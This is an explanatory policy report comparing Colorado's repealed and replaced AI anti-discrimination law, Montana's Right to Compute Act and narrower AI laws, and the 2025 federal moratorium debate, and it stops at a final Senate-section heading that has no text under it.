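# Montana's light-touch AI policy, Colorado's discrimination law and the federal preemption debate

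## What Colorado's AI discrimination law required, and why Colorado replaced it

Colorado and Montana took opposite approaches to regulating artificial intelligence (AI). In 2024 Colorado passed the first state law to give companies that build or use AI a general duty to guard against discrimination. Montana passed a Right to Compute Act in 2025, which limits how government may restrict computing tools, and otherwise relied on existing law and narrow bans. Opponents of Colorado's law soon compared the two states. Americans for Tax Reform's *Colorado Lawmakers Admit They Were Wrong on AI* presented Montana and Utah as the states to copy.

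Colorado's law never took effect. The legislature postponed it in 2025 and replaced it with a narrower one in May 2026, so companies never had to perform most of the duties in the original law.

### The duties in SB 24-205

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) applied mainly to "high-risk" AI systems, which make a "consequential decision" or are a "substantial factor" in making one. A consequential decision was one with a material legal or similarly significant effect on whether a Colorado resident gets education, a job, a loan or other financial service, an essential government service, health care, housing, insurance or legal services, or on their cost or terms. The "substantial factor" test was easy to meet because the system's output only had to assist in the decision and be capable of altering the outcome. A tool that ranks job applicants would have been covered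 even if a recruiter made the final decision. Calculators, spreadsheets and spam filters were exempt unless they made a consequential decision or were a substantial factor in one.

The law defined algorithmic discrimination as unlawful differential treatment or impact that results from the use of an AI system and disfavors people because of their race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait. This covered both disparate treatment, which in US discrimination law means that someone fares worse because of a protected trait, and disparate impact, which means that an apparently neutral rule puts a protected group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. A lending model that never receives an applicant's race can still have a disparate impact if it relies on something that correlates with race, such as an address. The legislature exempted the use of a system solely to test for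 bias, or solely to widen a pool of applicants or customers "to increase diversity or redress historical discrimination". The diversity exemption was later challenged in court.

Developers, who build a system, and deployers, who use it in their business, had to take reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. A developer's duty covered the uses it intended and contracted for. The developer had to give deployers summaries of the training data, a description of the system's limitations and how it had tested for discrimination, and instructions for monitoring. If it learned that its system had probably caused discrimination, it had 90 days to tell the attorney general and every deployer it knew of.

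Deployers had more to do:

- They had to run a risk-management program, with staff and procedures for finding and reducing discrimination. The yardstick was a recognized standard such as the AI framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency.
- They had to complete an impact assessment of each system, at least once a year and within 90 days of any substantial modification. It covered the system's purpose, its data, its known limitations, the risk of discrimination and the steps taken against that risk.
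- They had to check every year that the system was not causing discrimination, and to report any they discovered to the attorney general within 90 days.

A deployer with fewer than fifty full-time employees could skip the program and the assessments if it did not train the system on its own data, used it only as the developer intended and gave consumers the developer's assessment. Insurers subject to Colorado's rules on insurance algorithms counted as compliant, as did banks under equivalent supervision.

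The law also gave rights to the people affected by these decisions. Before a decision, the deployer had to notify the person and describe the system in plain language. If the decision went against the person, the deployer had to state the main reasons, how much the system had contributed, and the type and source of the data it had processed. The person could then correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where technically feasible.

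Only the attorney general could enforce the law; individuals could not sue under it. A company that had followed the required steps was presumed to have used reasonable care, though the attorney general could try to rebut that presumption. SB 24-205 made a violation a deceptive trade practice under the state's Consumer Protection Act instead of setting its own fine. The maximum penalty under that act is $20,000 per violation. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That’s Not Enough* (2026) gives this figure for the replacement law, which relies on the same act.

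### Whether the duty should come before the harm

The case for such a law is that rejected applicants often know too little to detect discrimination. They often don't know that a model scored them, what data it used or how other people scored. Without that comparison, nobody can show that the system disadvantages a group, and the applicant may have no reason to suspect it. The developer and the deployer have the information and can test the system before it affects thousands of decisions. Ordinary discrimination law relies mostly on complaints, which may never come in these cases. On this view, companies have to look for bias first and tell people about the system afterwards. Manny for Colorado's *Colorado Passes First-in-the-Nation Artificial Intelligence Consumer Protection Law* (2024), a release from House sponsor Manny Rutinel, presented the law as a set of "reasonable standards for transparency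 and accountability".

The technology industry group Chamber of Progress (2024) answered that a duty confined to AI ignores discrimination by people, and that legislators should strengthen general civil rights law instead. It added that one cannot always identify the source of a discriminatory outcome, which may be the training data or the human who approves the result. That makes it harder to show which company failed to take care. But if the companies cannot trace the cause, an applicant with no access to the system is even less likely to, which is an argument for requiring the companies to keep records and run tests.

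Governor Jared Polis, a Democrat and former internet entrepreneur, signed the bill "with reservations" on May 17, 2024. The Sum & Substance's *"With reservations," Polis signs landmark AI regulation bill* (2024) quotes his signing letter, which warned of a "complex compliance regime" and of a patchwork of state rules that would hold back innovation and competition. He also objected that the law regulated results regardless of intent, according to Colorado Newsline's *Colorado becomes first state with sweeping artificial intelligence regulations* (2024).

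Supporters could fairly reply to the objection about intent that the law's definition covered only "unlawful" treatment or impact. Requiring intent would also have excluded most of the bias they worried about, which tends to come from data and seldom from a wish to discriminate. On the burden, Senate Majority Leader Robert Rodriguez, the bill's main sponsor, told the Senate that he had narrowed the bill from a much broader range of technologies to high-risk discrimination. He also noted that the attorney general could take comments and write rules during the 21 months before the law took effect.

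The patchwork objection was harder to answer. Rodriguez had drafted his bill with Connecticut senator James Maroney so that the two states would pass identical laws for others to adopt. Then Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, threatened a veto, and The Sum & Substance reported that Rodriguez chose to go ahead alone.

In an open letter of June 13, 2024, within a month of the signing, the governor, the attorney general and the law's sponsor promised to revise the law (Polis, Weiser and Rodriguez, 2024). They said they would narrow the definition of AI, focus on developers and spare smaller companies that use AI inside other software, and replace "a proactive disclosure regime" with investigation after the fact. By agreeing to the last change, Rodriguez, the sponsor, gave up much of the case for the law.

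Attorney General Phil Weiser, also a Democrat, became the law's most consequential critic because he alone would enforce it. In 2024 his office had testified that the bill had too few guardrails. A year later Weiser (2025), in *Attorney General Phil Weiser Testimony on Senate Bill 25-318*, told a Senate committee that ordinary software increasingly contains AI, so the duties on deployers would fall on all sorts of organizations that were unprepared for them. He wanted deployers to disclose their use of AI and developers to handle the "costly" impact assessments, with an exemption for start-ups. He warned that policing deployers would be "a massive enforcement challenge" for his department.

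The 2024 law partly addressed this by exempting deployers with fewer than fifty employees. One reason to keep larger deployers covered is that an employer may customize a hiring tool with its own data or use it in ways the developer did not plan, and the developer cannot assess changes or uses it does not see. But Weiser's point about enforcement is hard to refute, because a duty protects few people if individuals cannot sue and the attorney general lacks the staff to enforce it.

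### Delay, lawsuit and repeal

Legislators introduced SB 25-318, their first attempt at the promised revision, about a week before the 2025 session ended. Weiser called it inadequate as introduced and recommended a year's delay if legislators could not fix it in the time left. They shelved the bill. Reed Smith's *Colorado’s hesitation in pioneering A.I. regulation* reports that Polis, US Senator Michael Bennet and two of the state's US representatives joined the call for a delay. In August, Broadband Breakfast's *State AG Warns Colorado AI Bill Could Drive Innovation Out of State* (2025) quoted Weiser telling a business conference, "This bill is really problematic, it needs to be fixed."

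Polis called a special session that month. Industry criticism stalled every substantive proposal, according to Arnold & Porter, and in the session's last days Rodriguez offered a bill that only moved the law's start date from February 1 to June 30, 2026. The governor then convened a working group of businesses, consumer advocates, hospitals and school districts, which released a draft replacement in March 2026.

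Few other states had followed Colorado by then. Virginia's governor vetoed the state's AI bill in March 2025, and Texas legislators rewrote theirs to require intent for a discrimination claim. Connecticut did pass a law in 2026, which focuses on AI in employment decisions.

Federal pressure also grew after a December 2025 executive order criticized Colorado's law. On April 9, 2026, xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the law in federal court in Denver. Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Joins Musk's xAI Suit Against Colorado AI Discrimination Law* (2026) described the case as a contest between developers' free speech rights and rules on algorithmic discrimination. The Justice Department (2026) moved to join the suit on April 24, arguing instead that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection, both by making companies prevent unintentional disparate impact and by exempting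 discrimination meant to advance diversity.

No court ruled on either argument before the repeal. On April 27 the judge approved an agreement between xAI and Weiser to delay enforcement. Arnold & Porter attribute the delay to the expected replacement of the law, not to the merits of the challenge. Complete Colorado (2026) reported that the agreement also covers any law replacing SB 24-205 that the legislature passed in the same session.

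Legislators introduced the replacement, SB 26-189, on a Friday evening in the last weeks of the session, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously the following Tuesday. Rodriguez sponsored it without enthusiasm. In Colorado Newsline's *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* (2026), he blamed technology companies' spending and the Trump administration's change of direction, and described the bill as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". Adam Fox, a consumer health advocate in the working group, defended it as a compromise by every side.

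Lobbying was probably one reason Colorado replaced the law, but it cannot be the only one. Rodriguez himself had agreed in June 2024 to move away from proactive disclosure, and the two officials who would have had to carry out the law had been asking for changes ever since. Polis signed SB 26-189 on May 14, 2026.

### What the replacement keeps and drops

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) regulates "automated decision-making technology", meaning technology that processes personal data and computes an output, such as a score or ranking, for use in decisions about individuals. The bill applies when that output "materially influences" a consequential decision.

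| | SB 24-205 (2024) | SB 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None beyond existing anti-discrimination law |
| Decisions | Eight areas | Seven areas, without legal services |
| Deployer's internal work | Risk-management program, impact assessments, annual reviews | Compliance records for three years |
| Developer's documentation | Includes discrimination risks, bias testing and data governance | Intended and harmful uses, types of training data, known limitations and risks, instructions |
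| Notice before the decision | Directly to the consumer where possible | A prominent public notice is enough |
| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, appeal to a human if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days; correction and human review on request, the review only as far as commercially reasonable |
| Reports of discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | None |
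| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the violation |

The new law is tougher in a few places. It covers conventional scoring software that might not have counted as AI under the old definition. It also defines human review as review by someone who is trained, has the authority to override the decision, considers the primary evidence, and does not simply default to the system's output. Violators get 60 days to fix violations, but the attorney general can refuse this to knowing or repeat violators, and the provision expires in 2030.

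SB 26-189 confirms that developers and deployers can both be liable for discrimination under existing state law, chiefly the Colorado Anti-Discrimination Act, and that courts should divide the fault between them. A developer is liable only for uses it intended, marketed or contracted for. Neither party can shift liability for its own discriminatory acts to the other by contract. A rejected applicant will now learn that a system played a part in the decision and can ask a person to review it, which is a real gain over ordinary discrimination law. But nobody has to test whether the system disadvantages a group, so evidence of that will still have to come from an investigation or a lawsuit.

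SB 26-189 applies to decisions made on or after January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by that date. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that the xAI case could delay the start.

### The Federal Trade Commission's objection

Colorado's narrower law did not end federal objections. On July 1, 2026, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) proposed a policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI. The agency's authority comes from Section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. According to Arnold & Porter's *FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026), the FTC reasons that AI companies lead consumers to expect outputs that serve the user's own objectives as accurately as possible. A company that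 quietly steers outputs toward some other objective therefore deceives consumers, even if it does so to comply with state law. The FTC (2026) argues that federal law implicitly overrides state laws that require such steering.

The agency's announcement accused Colorado of coercing companies into altering their models' outputs, though News From The States noted that the legislature had already repealed the ban on algorithmic discrimination. In its proposed statement, the agency acknowledges the repeal but maintains that "the new version poses many of the same concerns". The agency argues that a developer that may be liable for discrimination arising from a customer's use of its product is under pressure to adjust the outputs.

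That pressure is real, but SB 26-189 creates no new standard of discrimination. It points to state civil rights law, which binds employers and lenders whether or not they use AI. The FTC's theory would seem to cover that law too whenever someone invokes it against an AI developer. A company can also adjust a model and disclose the change. Arnold & Porter expects states to argue that anti-discrimination rules can coexist with truthful disclosure, and the FTC to respond that some adjustments are too hard to disclose fully. The FTC took comments until July 31, 2026. A final policy statement would only announce how the agency intends to apply Section 5, and a court would have to decide whether that section displaces Colorado's law.

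## What Montana enacted instead, and the reasons its lawmakers gave

No one in Montana seems to have proposed a law like Colorado's. The state's legislature meets only briefly every two years, and MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025) counted 48 AI-related bills in the 2025 session. *Artificial Intelligence Update*, by the state labor department's chief lawyer, Quinlan O'Connor, reviews the measures that passed, none of which puts general duties on companies that build or use high-risk AI. Press coverage of the session mentions no failed bill that would have done so.

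The proposal nearest to Colorado's approach was fairly similar to it but covered only one kind of decision. Rep. Jill Cohenour, a Democrat from East Helena, wanted to regulate health insurers that use AI or other software to judge whether a treatment is medically necessary. Under the Montana Legislature's *House Bill No. 556* (2025), only a licensed physician or another qualified professional could have denied, delayed or changed care on those grounds, after considering the patient's own history. Insurers would also have had to review the software's performance periodically, open it to state audits and make sure that its use did not discriminate, "directly or indirectly", in violation of existing law.

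BlueCross BlueShield of Montana opposed the bill at its hearing on February 28. According to the Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana*, the insurer called the bill "vague" and said that it used automation only to approve requests, never to deny them. Cohenour wanted insurers to "open their books" so that regulators could look for bias in algorithms that learn on their own. If the insurer described its practice correctly, the ban on automated denials would have affected it little. Its complaint about vagueness was stronger, because one clause required that the software not "directly or indirectly cause harm to the enrollee" but did not define harm.

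The House Business and Labor Committee tabled the bill the next day, according to Open States' *HB 556* (2025), so it never reached the House floor. The margin is uncertain because BillSponsor's *Montana House Bill 556* (2025) shows only eight unnamed votes for tabling, too few to carry a motion in a committee of twenty. The bill's co-sponsors included Sen. Daniel Zolnikov of Billings and Rep. Braxton Mitchell of Columbia Falls, the Republicans behind the session's best-known AI laws, so at least these two did not object to every duty on private users of AI.

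### The Right to Compute Act

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), which Zolnikov introduced as Senate Bill 212, became law on April 16, 2025. The act, the first state law of its kind, protects the private ownership and use of "computational resources" for lawful purposes. The term covers almost anything that processes data, including hardware, software, algorithms and machine learning. Any state or local government restriction on that ownership or use must be "demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to fulfill a compelling government interest".

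This is essentially strict scrutiny, the most demanding test that US courts apply to a government restriction. Most economic regulation faces a much easier test, rational basis review. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* explains that a court applying this test will uphold a law if the judge can conceive of any reason it might serve a government objective, even one the legislature never mentioned.

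The Act defines a compelling interest as one "of the highest order in protecting the public" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. It gives four examples:

- making sure that critical infrastructure under AI control has a risk-management policy
- addressing conduct that deceives or defrauds the public
- protecting people, especially minors, from those who knowingly distribute harmful deepfakes
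- preventing or abating nuisances from data centers

The list does not mention discrimination, but it is not exhaustive. As introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) recognized only interests in "public health or safety", and a rule against biased lending software would have fitted poorly under either. The final text drops that limit.

Legislators also removed the bill's strongest safety requirement. The first version would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as a dam or an electric substation, to be able to switch the system off and return to human control within a reasonable time. Operators would also have had to test a fallback plan and review it every year. The enacted law requires only a "reasonable" risk-management policy that considers a recognized standard, and operators may write it after they deploy the system. The law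 sets no deadline or penalty. Some accounts still describe the first version. The short title in the legislature's records refers to "requiring shutdowns", and Western MT News reported that the signed law requires a shutdown mechanism and annual reviews.

Even the weaker duty may cover few systems. It applies only to "critical" AI, which makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision". Colorado's law defined high-risk AI in nearly the same words but listed the decisions it meant, such as those on jobs and loans, while Montana's Act has no such list. If a court borrowed Colorado's meaning, software that opens a dam's gates would not be making a consequential decision, and the duty would not apply to its operator.

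The Senate passed the bill 50–0. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025), a database of the news site Montana Free Press, shows that the House committee also approved it unanimously, with all eight of its Democrats in favor. A week later the full House passed it 61–38, with only three Democrats voting yes. The vote record does not show why Democratic support fell.

### Whether the Act could stop a Colorado-style law

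The Act is an ordinary statute, codified as seven sections of Title 2 in a chapter on state agency actions that affect private property. Such a statute generally cannot bind later legislatures, so they could repeal it, amend it or pass an AI law that expressly overrides it. Even without such wording, courts that cannot reconcile two statutes usually follow the later and more specific one.

Appleseed AI therefore overstates the Act's force by presenting it as a requirement that Montana's legislature justify its AI laws with evidence. The Act can hold agencies, counties and cities to that standard because they cannot override a state statute. For the legislature, it is more a statement of policy, which opponents of a new bill can cite against it.

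The Act's findings tie the right to compute to two provisions of the Montana constitution, on property and on free expression. If the state's courts adopted that reading, the right would bind every later legislature, but the courts don't have to accept the legislature's view of the constitution. The scope of the Act's operative sentence is also somewhat unclear. It covers restrictions "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression", and a court could read those words to mean that a challenger must first show such an infringement. In that case, the Act would add little to the protection the constitution already provides.

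If a court did apply the full test to a copy of Colorado's 2024 law, the state could probably show a compelling interest, since US courts have long treated preventing discrimination as one. It would have more trouble with narrow tailoring, because the law would require yearly assessments of every covered system, even those nobody had reason to suspect. A rule limited to disclosure, or to tools with a record of biased results, would stand a better chance. The James Madison Institute (2025), a free-market think tank that favors laws like Montana's, says they shift the burden onto government to show that regulation is required. That seems about right for agencies and local governments.

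### The narrower laws

Montana passed several other AI laws in the same session, each aimed at a particular use. The one closest to Colorado's concerns is the Montana Legislature's *HB 178* (2025), which Mitchell sponsored. It applies only to state and local government, and forbids using AI to classify people by behavior, socioeconomic status or personal characteristics if the result is "unlawful discrimination or a disparate impact". Colorado's definition covered only unlawful impact. Montana's wording doesn't require a disparate impact to be unlawful, so on its face the rule for Montana's agencies is stricter than Colorado's rule for companies.

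HB 178 also requires human review of any AI recommendation or decision that could affect a person's "rights, duties, or privileges and immunities". The reviewer must be a public official or employee with reasonable training in AI and the power to reject the result. *Montana Lawmakers Move to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* (Sagner, 2025) gives Mitchell's example of Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people with low incomes: if a system finds an applicant ineligible, a state worker has to check the rejection. The applicant does not have to request this review, as they would under Colorado's laws. HB 178 provides no way to discover a disparate impact, since it does not require agencies to test their systems. It also sets no penalty.

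The remaining laws, all passed by the Montana Legislature in 2025, deal with fabricated or unauthorized depictions of people. *SB 25* covers election deepfakes, and Public Citizen's *25 States Enact Laws to Regulate Election Deepfakes* counted Montana as the 25th state with such a law. *HB 513* gives residents a property right in their name, voice and likeness. Two criminal laws, *SB 413* and *HB 514*, both cover synthetic sexual images. HB 514 also covers real ones, but it requires a purpose such as harassment or extortion, while SB 413 can punish someone who shares the images with no wish to harm or profit.

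| Law | What it forbids or requires | Consequences | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 178, government AI | Bans manipulation, discriminatory classification and most surveillance of public spaces; requires disclosure and human review | None stated | October 2025 |
| SB 25, election deepfakes | Within 60 days of the start of voting, no paid or sponsored deepfake of a candidate or party without a set disclaimer; exempts satire and some news coverage | Injunction, damages, civil penalties; possible felony charge after a third finding | October 2025 |
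| HB 513, likeness | No knowing commercial use of an unauthorized digital replica of a person's voice or appearance; the right lasts 20 years after death | Damages plus profits | January 2026 |
| SB 413, explicit deepfakes | No disclosure without consent where it would foreseeably cause serious distress, or with intent to harm; no extortion | Up to 1 year in jail for a first offense, 10 years in prison if the victim is a minor | May 2025 |
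| HB 514, sexual images, real or fabricated | No publication meant to harass, harm or profit; no extortion | Up to 6 months in jail at first, then up to 5 years in prison | October 2025 |

Most of these laws punish the person who makes or spreads the harmful material. HB 513 also applies to developers, but only those who distribute a tool knowing that its primary purpose is producing unauthorized replicas of a particular, identified person for commercial use. A company that offers a general image generator is not liable under that clause merely because a customer misuses it.

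Montana regulates companies more heavily on personal data. According to Orrick, a law firm that tracks state AI laws, Montana's consumer privacy act lets people opt out of automated profiling used for decisions on matters such as loans, housing and insurance, and makes companies assess the risks of such profiling. This is the closest Montana comes to a general rule on automated decisions, and it dates from 2023, before Colorado's AI law. In 2025 the legislature passed a bill by Zolnikov to strengthen the privacy act. Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader* reports that the bill halved the act's main threshold to 25,000 consumers, allowed fines of up to $7,500 per violation and ended the 60-day period companies had to fix violations. A year later Colorado included a similar 60-day period in its replacement AI law.

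### Why Zolnikov and his allies chose this course

Senator Zolnikov thought that a state should permit new technology first and restrict it afterwards, one harm at a time. "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way," he told the Daily Montanan, adding that other states were "basically trying to ban everything". That description was unfair to Colorado, whose law banned no system and let companies keep using high-risk AI if they took reasonable care. But his approach does explain how the session's laws fit together. In *Montana lawmakers consider regulations for artificial intelligence* (Desroches, 2025), he described a right to compute "except for these things that we are going to clearly articulate", and the deepfake bills then supplied some of the exceptions.

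Zolnikov also wanted to avoid "falling in the trap of supporting big tech versus open (source)", meaning rules that large companies can afford to follow and small developers cannot. Colorado offers some support for that concern, since the governor and the law's sponsor promised within a month to spare smaller companies. Zolnikov gave a cultural reason as well, telling a committee that Americans once found innovation exciting and that there was now "a lot of fear of the unknown".

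Zolnikov also supported some technology regulation. "The foundation of good AI legislation is privacy legislation," he told Sagner, and his bills that year also required companies to get express consent before collecting data from people's brains. His positions seem to share the aim of protecting individuals' control over their property and personal information from companies as well as the state.

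SB 212 came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Montana. Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, sits on the institute's board, so his support and the institute's are not independent. The institute used similar language about Zolnikov's other work that session, praising a bill on cryptocurrency companies as a "win for digital freedom" that would bring "legal clarity".

Allies outside the state made a more specific case against laws like Colorado's. *Protecting our right to compute* (2025), an opinion piece in the Hawaii Tribune-Herald, argued that existing laws already address harmful conduct and that many AI bills duplicate them at unnecessary cost. It argued that government should limit freedom only in response to demonstrated harm, not "hypothetical risks". *AI* (2025), the Abundance Institute's November presentation to a Montana legislative committee, listed the right to compute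 among state policies to follow, along with a "Technology-Neutral Anti-Discrimination Clarification Act". That act's title suggests a law confirming that ordinary discrimination rules apply to AI.

The duplication argument is right that existing law already forbids employers to discriminate with software. But it does not address the main argument for Colorado's law, which is that rejected applicants rarely know enough to complain. Montana's legislators evidently thought existing law was not enough for deepfakes, since they created new crimes and a new property right.

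Governor Greg Gianforte's reasons are less clear. Pluribus News and MultiState reported that Gianforte, a Republican, had signed SB 212, but quoted no explanation from him. According to Montana Free Press, he also signed HB 178, SB 25, SB 413 and HB 513 between May 5 and May 13. His decision not to veto any of these four bills suggests that he did not oppose all state regulation of AI.

Cohenour shared the preference for narrow laws but thought Montana was moving too slowly. AI was developing so fast, the representative told the Daily Montanan, that "we're way behind the eight ball". Cohenour objected on principle to its use in insurance, saying "AI and algorithms should not be determining what kind of healthcare somebody gets." House Minority Leader Katie Sullivan, another Democrat, supported HB 178, arguing that it is easier to limit a technology before government and companies commonly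 use it. That argument conflicts with Zolnikov's and would apply equally to private employers and lenders.

The Montana Legislature left that question to a study. Its *HJ 4* requested a review of AI's risks and the liability of developers and deployers, to be finished by September 15, 2026, and reported to the next legislature. The committee that took on the study chose the lowest of three staffing levels, about 430 hours of work. That plan covered existing Montana law, a panel on state agencies and an expert presentation. It left out a closer look at AI's effects on employment and legal rights, which would have been the most useful part for judging whether Montana needed a law like Colorado's.

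### A biased hiring tool in Denver and in Billings

Suppose a company with 200 employees hires for offices in Denver and Billings, using software that transcribes video interviews and scores the answers. According to O'Connor's presentation, the chief data scientist of HireVue, which sells interview software, found that most stuttering did not affect the software's transcriptions and predictions, but repeating whole strings of words did. Suppose one applicant in each city stutters in this way. Both get low scores, and the company rejects them.

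In Denver, if SB 24-205 had taken effect, the company would have had to assess the tool for discrimination before the interview and tell the applicant that it was using the tool. After the rejection, it would have had to explain its main reasons and how the system contributed to them, and offer an appeal, with human review if feasible. The assessment might have caught the problem, as HireVue's own tests did, but those tests involved extreme cases of stuttering, which a routine check could easily leave out. The applicant could not have sued under SB 24-205, but could have used the company's explanation in an ordinary disability discrimination claim.

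The rejection may be just as unlawful in Billings. The Montana Human Rights Act and the federal Americans with Disabilities Act both prohibit disability discrimination in hiring, and using software is no defense. The Right to Compute Act would not help the company either, since it protects only lawful uses. But no Montana law requires a private employer to test the tool or tell the applicant that software scored the interview. The privacy act's opt-out probably does not help the applicant, because the act generally excludes people acting in an employment context. The applicant would have to suspect the software and file a complaint with the state's Human Rights Bureau, normally within 180 days, before an investigator or a court could demand the scores and the vendor's test results.

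If the employer were the city of Billings, HB 178 would forbid discriminatory use of the tool. It might also require a trained employee to review the rejection, if a court counted the chance of a public job among a person's rights or privileges.

Montana's approach saves the company the cost of a yearly assessment, which would find nothing if the tool is sound. But a biased tool would harm the applicant in Billings, who may never find out why the company rejected them.

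## How Montana figured in the 2025 fight in Congress over state AI laws

In May 2025, a month after Montana's Right to Compute Act became law, Republicans in the US House of Representatives proposed to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. This moratorium was a form of federal preemption, in which federal law overrides state law. It would have blocked enforcement of Colorado's discrimination law, which had not yet taken effect, and of parts of several Montana laws.

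The two governors' positions were the opposite of what their states' laws might suggest. Montana's Greg Gianforte asked Congress to drop the moratorium after signing the Right to Compute Act, while Colorado's Jared Polis supported it despite having signed the first general law against AI discrimination.

### What the House passed

House Republicans attached the moratorium to a $500 million plan to modernize the Commerce Department's computer systems with AI. This made the moratorium part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the budget bill that carried much of President Trump's agenda. The bill could pass the Senate with a simple majority, while a separate AI bill would usually have needed 60 votes.

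The first version of the moratorium, in the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Committee Print* (2025), covered any state or local law "regulating" AI. The House Rules Committee later exempted provisions that carry a criminal penalty, according to Tech Policy Press' *US House Passes 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Laws*. IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate* reports that the change was meant partly to protect enforcement against child sexual abuse material. The Rules Committee also rejected an attempt by Rep. Luz Rivas, a California Democrat, to remove the moratorium. The House passed the whole bill on May 22. The vote was 215–214, according to Route Fifty's *House-passed budget bill includes state AI moratorium* (2025).

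AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025) reproduces the text that passed. The section would have barred states until 2035 from enforcing any law "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had entered interstate commerce. States could still have passed such laws. The section defined an automated decision system as any process based on machine learning, statistics or data analytics that produces a score, classification or recommendation to "materially influence or replace human decision making". That definition would probably have covered ordinary credit scoring.

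The text made exceptions for:

- laws whose main purpose and effect is to remove legal obstacles to AI or speed up its adoption
- requirements that come from federal law, or from a general law that treats AI like other systems with comparable functions
- reasonable, cost-based fees that treat AI like those other systems
- provisions whose violation carries a criminal penalty

Frazier and Thierer (2025), who supported the moratorium, presented the first three conditions as separate exceptions in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*. But the bill joined them with "and", so on a literal reading a law had to satisfy all three. A civil rights law would then not qualify, because its purpose is not to promote AI. A court would probably have avoided that result, perhaps by holding that a general civil rights law does not regulate AI. Frazier and Thierer also noted that courts often read an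 ambiguous federal law as preserving the states' traditional powers.

Their main argument for the moratorium was that legislators, mostly in the states, had introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in five months, and that small companies could not keep up with 50 sets of rules. They noted that Congress had stopped states from taxing internet access in the 1990s without creating another tax to replace those taxes. Existing laws on fraud, defective products and discrimination would still apply to AI.

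In *Federal Preemption of AI Regulation*, a paper for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Haykel (2025) agreed that uniform rules could help start-ups but objected that Congress would suspend state protections without enacting any of its own. In Montana, those protections included parts of the new deepfake laws.

### What the moratorium would have done to Montana's laws

| Montana law | Probable effect of the House text |
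|---|---|
| Right to compute (SB 212) | None |
| Risk policy for AI in critical infrastructure (SB 212) | Suspended |
| Government use of AI (HB 178) | Disputed |
| Election deepfakes (SB 25) | Lawsuits and civil penalties suspended; criminal penalties exempt |
| Name, voice and likeness (HB 513) | Rules on digital replicas suspended; the general right unaffected |
| Explicit images (SB 413 and HB 514) | Criminal penalties exempt; civil claims over fabricated images at risk |
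| Automated profiling (consumer privacy act) | Opt-out and risk assessments probably suspended |
| Discrimination (Montana Human Rights Act) | None |

The moratorium would have covered laws that regulate AI, so it probably would not have affected the right to compute in SB 212, which restrains government. If a court had disagreed, Montana could have argued that the Act qualified for an exception because it removes legal obstacles to AI. The Act also requires a risk-management policy for some AI systems in critical infrastructure, which does regulate AI. Suspending that requirement would have made little practical difference, because Montana set no deadline or penalty for it.

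Analysts disagreed about whether the moratorium would block laws such as HB 178, which limits how state and local agencies use AI. Haykel thought a New Hampshire law with similar bans would probably survive because it does not regulate AI in interstate commerce. MultiState, in *Congressional AI Moratorium Faces Legislative Hurdles as States Push Back*, also expected states to keep their rules for agencies. But Senator Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, argued in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* that states would lose control over how their agencies use commercial AI products, and gave the same New Hampshire law as an example. Her reading seems closer to the moratorium's wording, since software sold nationwide has entered interstate commerce no matter who uses it. Montana's agencies could still have followed HB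 178 voluntarily, because the moratorium barred only enforcement.

Cantwell listed SB 25, the election deepfake law, among laws without criminal penalties, but Orrick lists possible imprisonment for repeat violations. The House exempted a provision only "to the extent" that violating it carries a criminal penalty. Montana could probably have kept SB 25's criminal penalties but lost the rest of the law, including candidates' right to sue. Even the criminal penalties might have had little effect, because they apply only after earlier violations, which would have been hard to establish with civil enforcement suspended. The state could have argued that SB 25 regulates campaign messages, not AI systems, but MultiState thought the moratorium would probably block disclaimer rules of this kind. *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* (Lutey, 2026) reports that a federal judge later ruled,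 in September 2026, that Montana could not enforce SB 25 against a former legislator and a political action committee.

Montana's most important loss would probably have been the profiling rules in its consumer privacy act. Cantwell counted Montana among 17 states whose residents would lose the right to opt out of automated profiling. Haykel was less sure and rated the loss of a similar right in Texas as possible. Frazier and Thierer expected privacy laws to survive if they did not single out AI. That defense would have been hard to use because the House defined automated decision systems broadly enough to include ordinary statistical scoring. A state would have struggled to find a comparable system outside the definition to show that its law treated both alike.

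Under the moratorium, Montana could still have relied on existing law, so the rejected job applicant in Billings could have filed a disability complaint under the Human Rights Act. But in Denver, the company would not have had to meet its duties under SB 24-205. The moratorium would also have restricted future legislatures. MultiState listed rules on insurers' use of AI to review treatment among those the moratorium would block, so Montana could not have enforced Rep. Jill Cohenour's failed insurance bill even if a later legislature had passed it.

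### The Senate version and the vote to remove it

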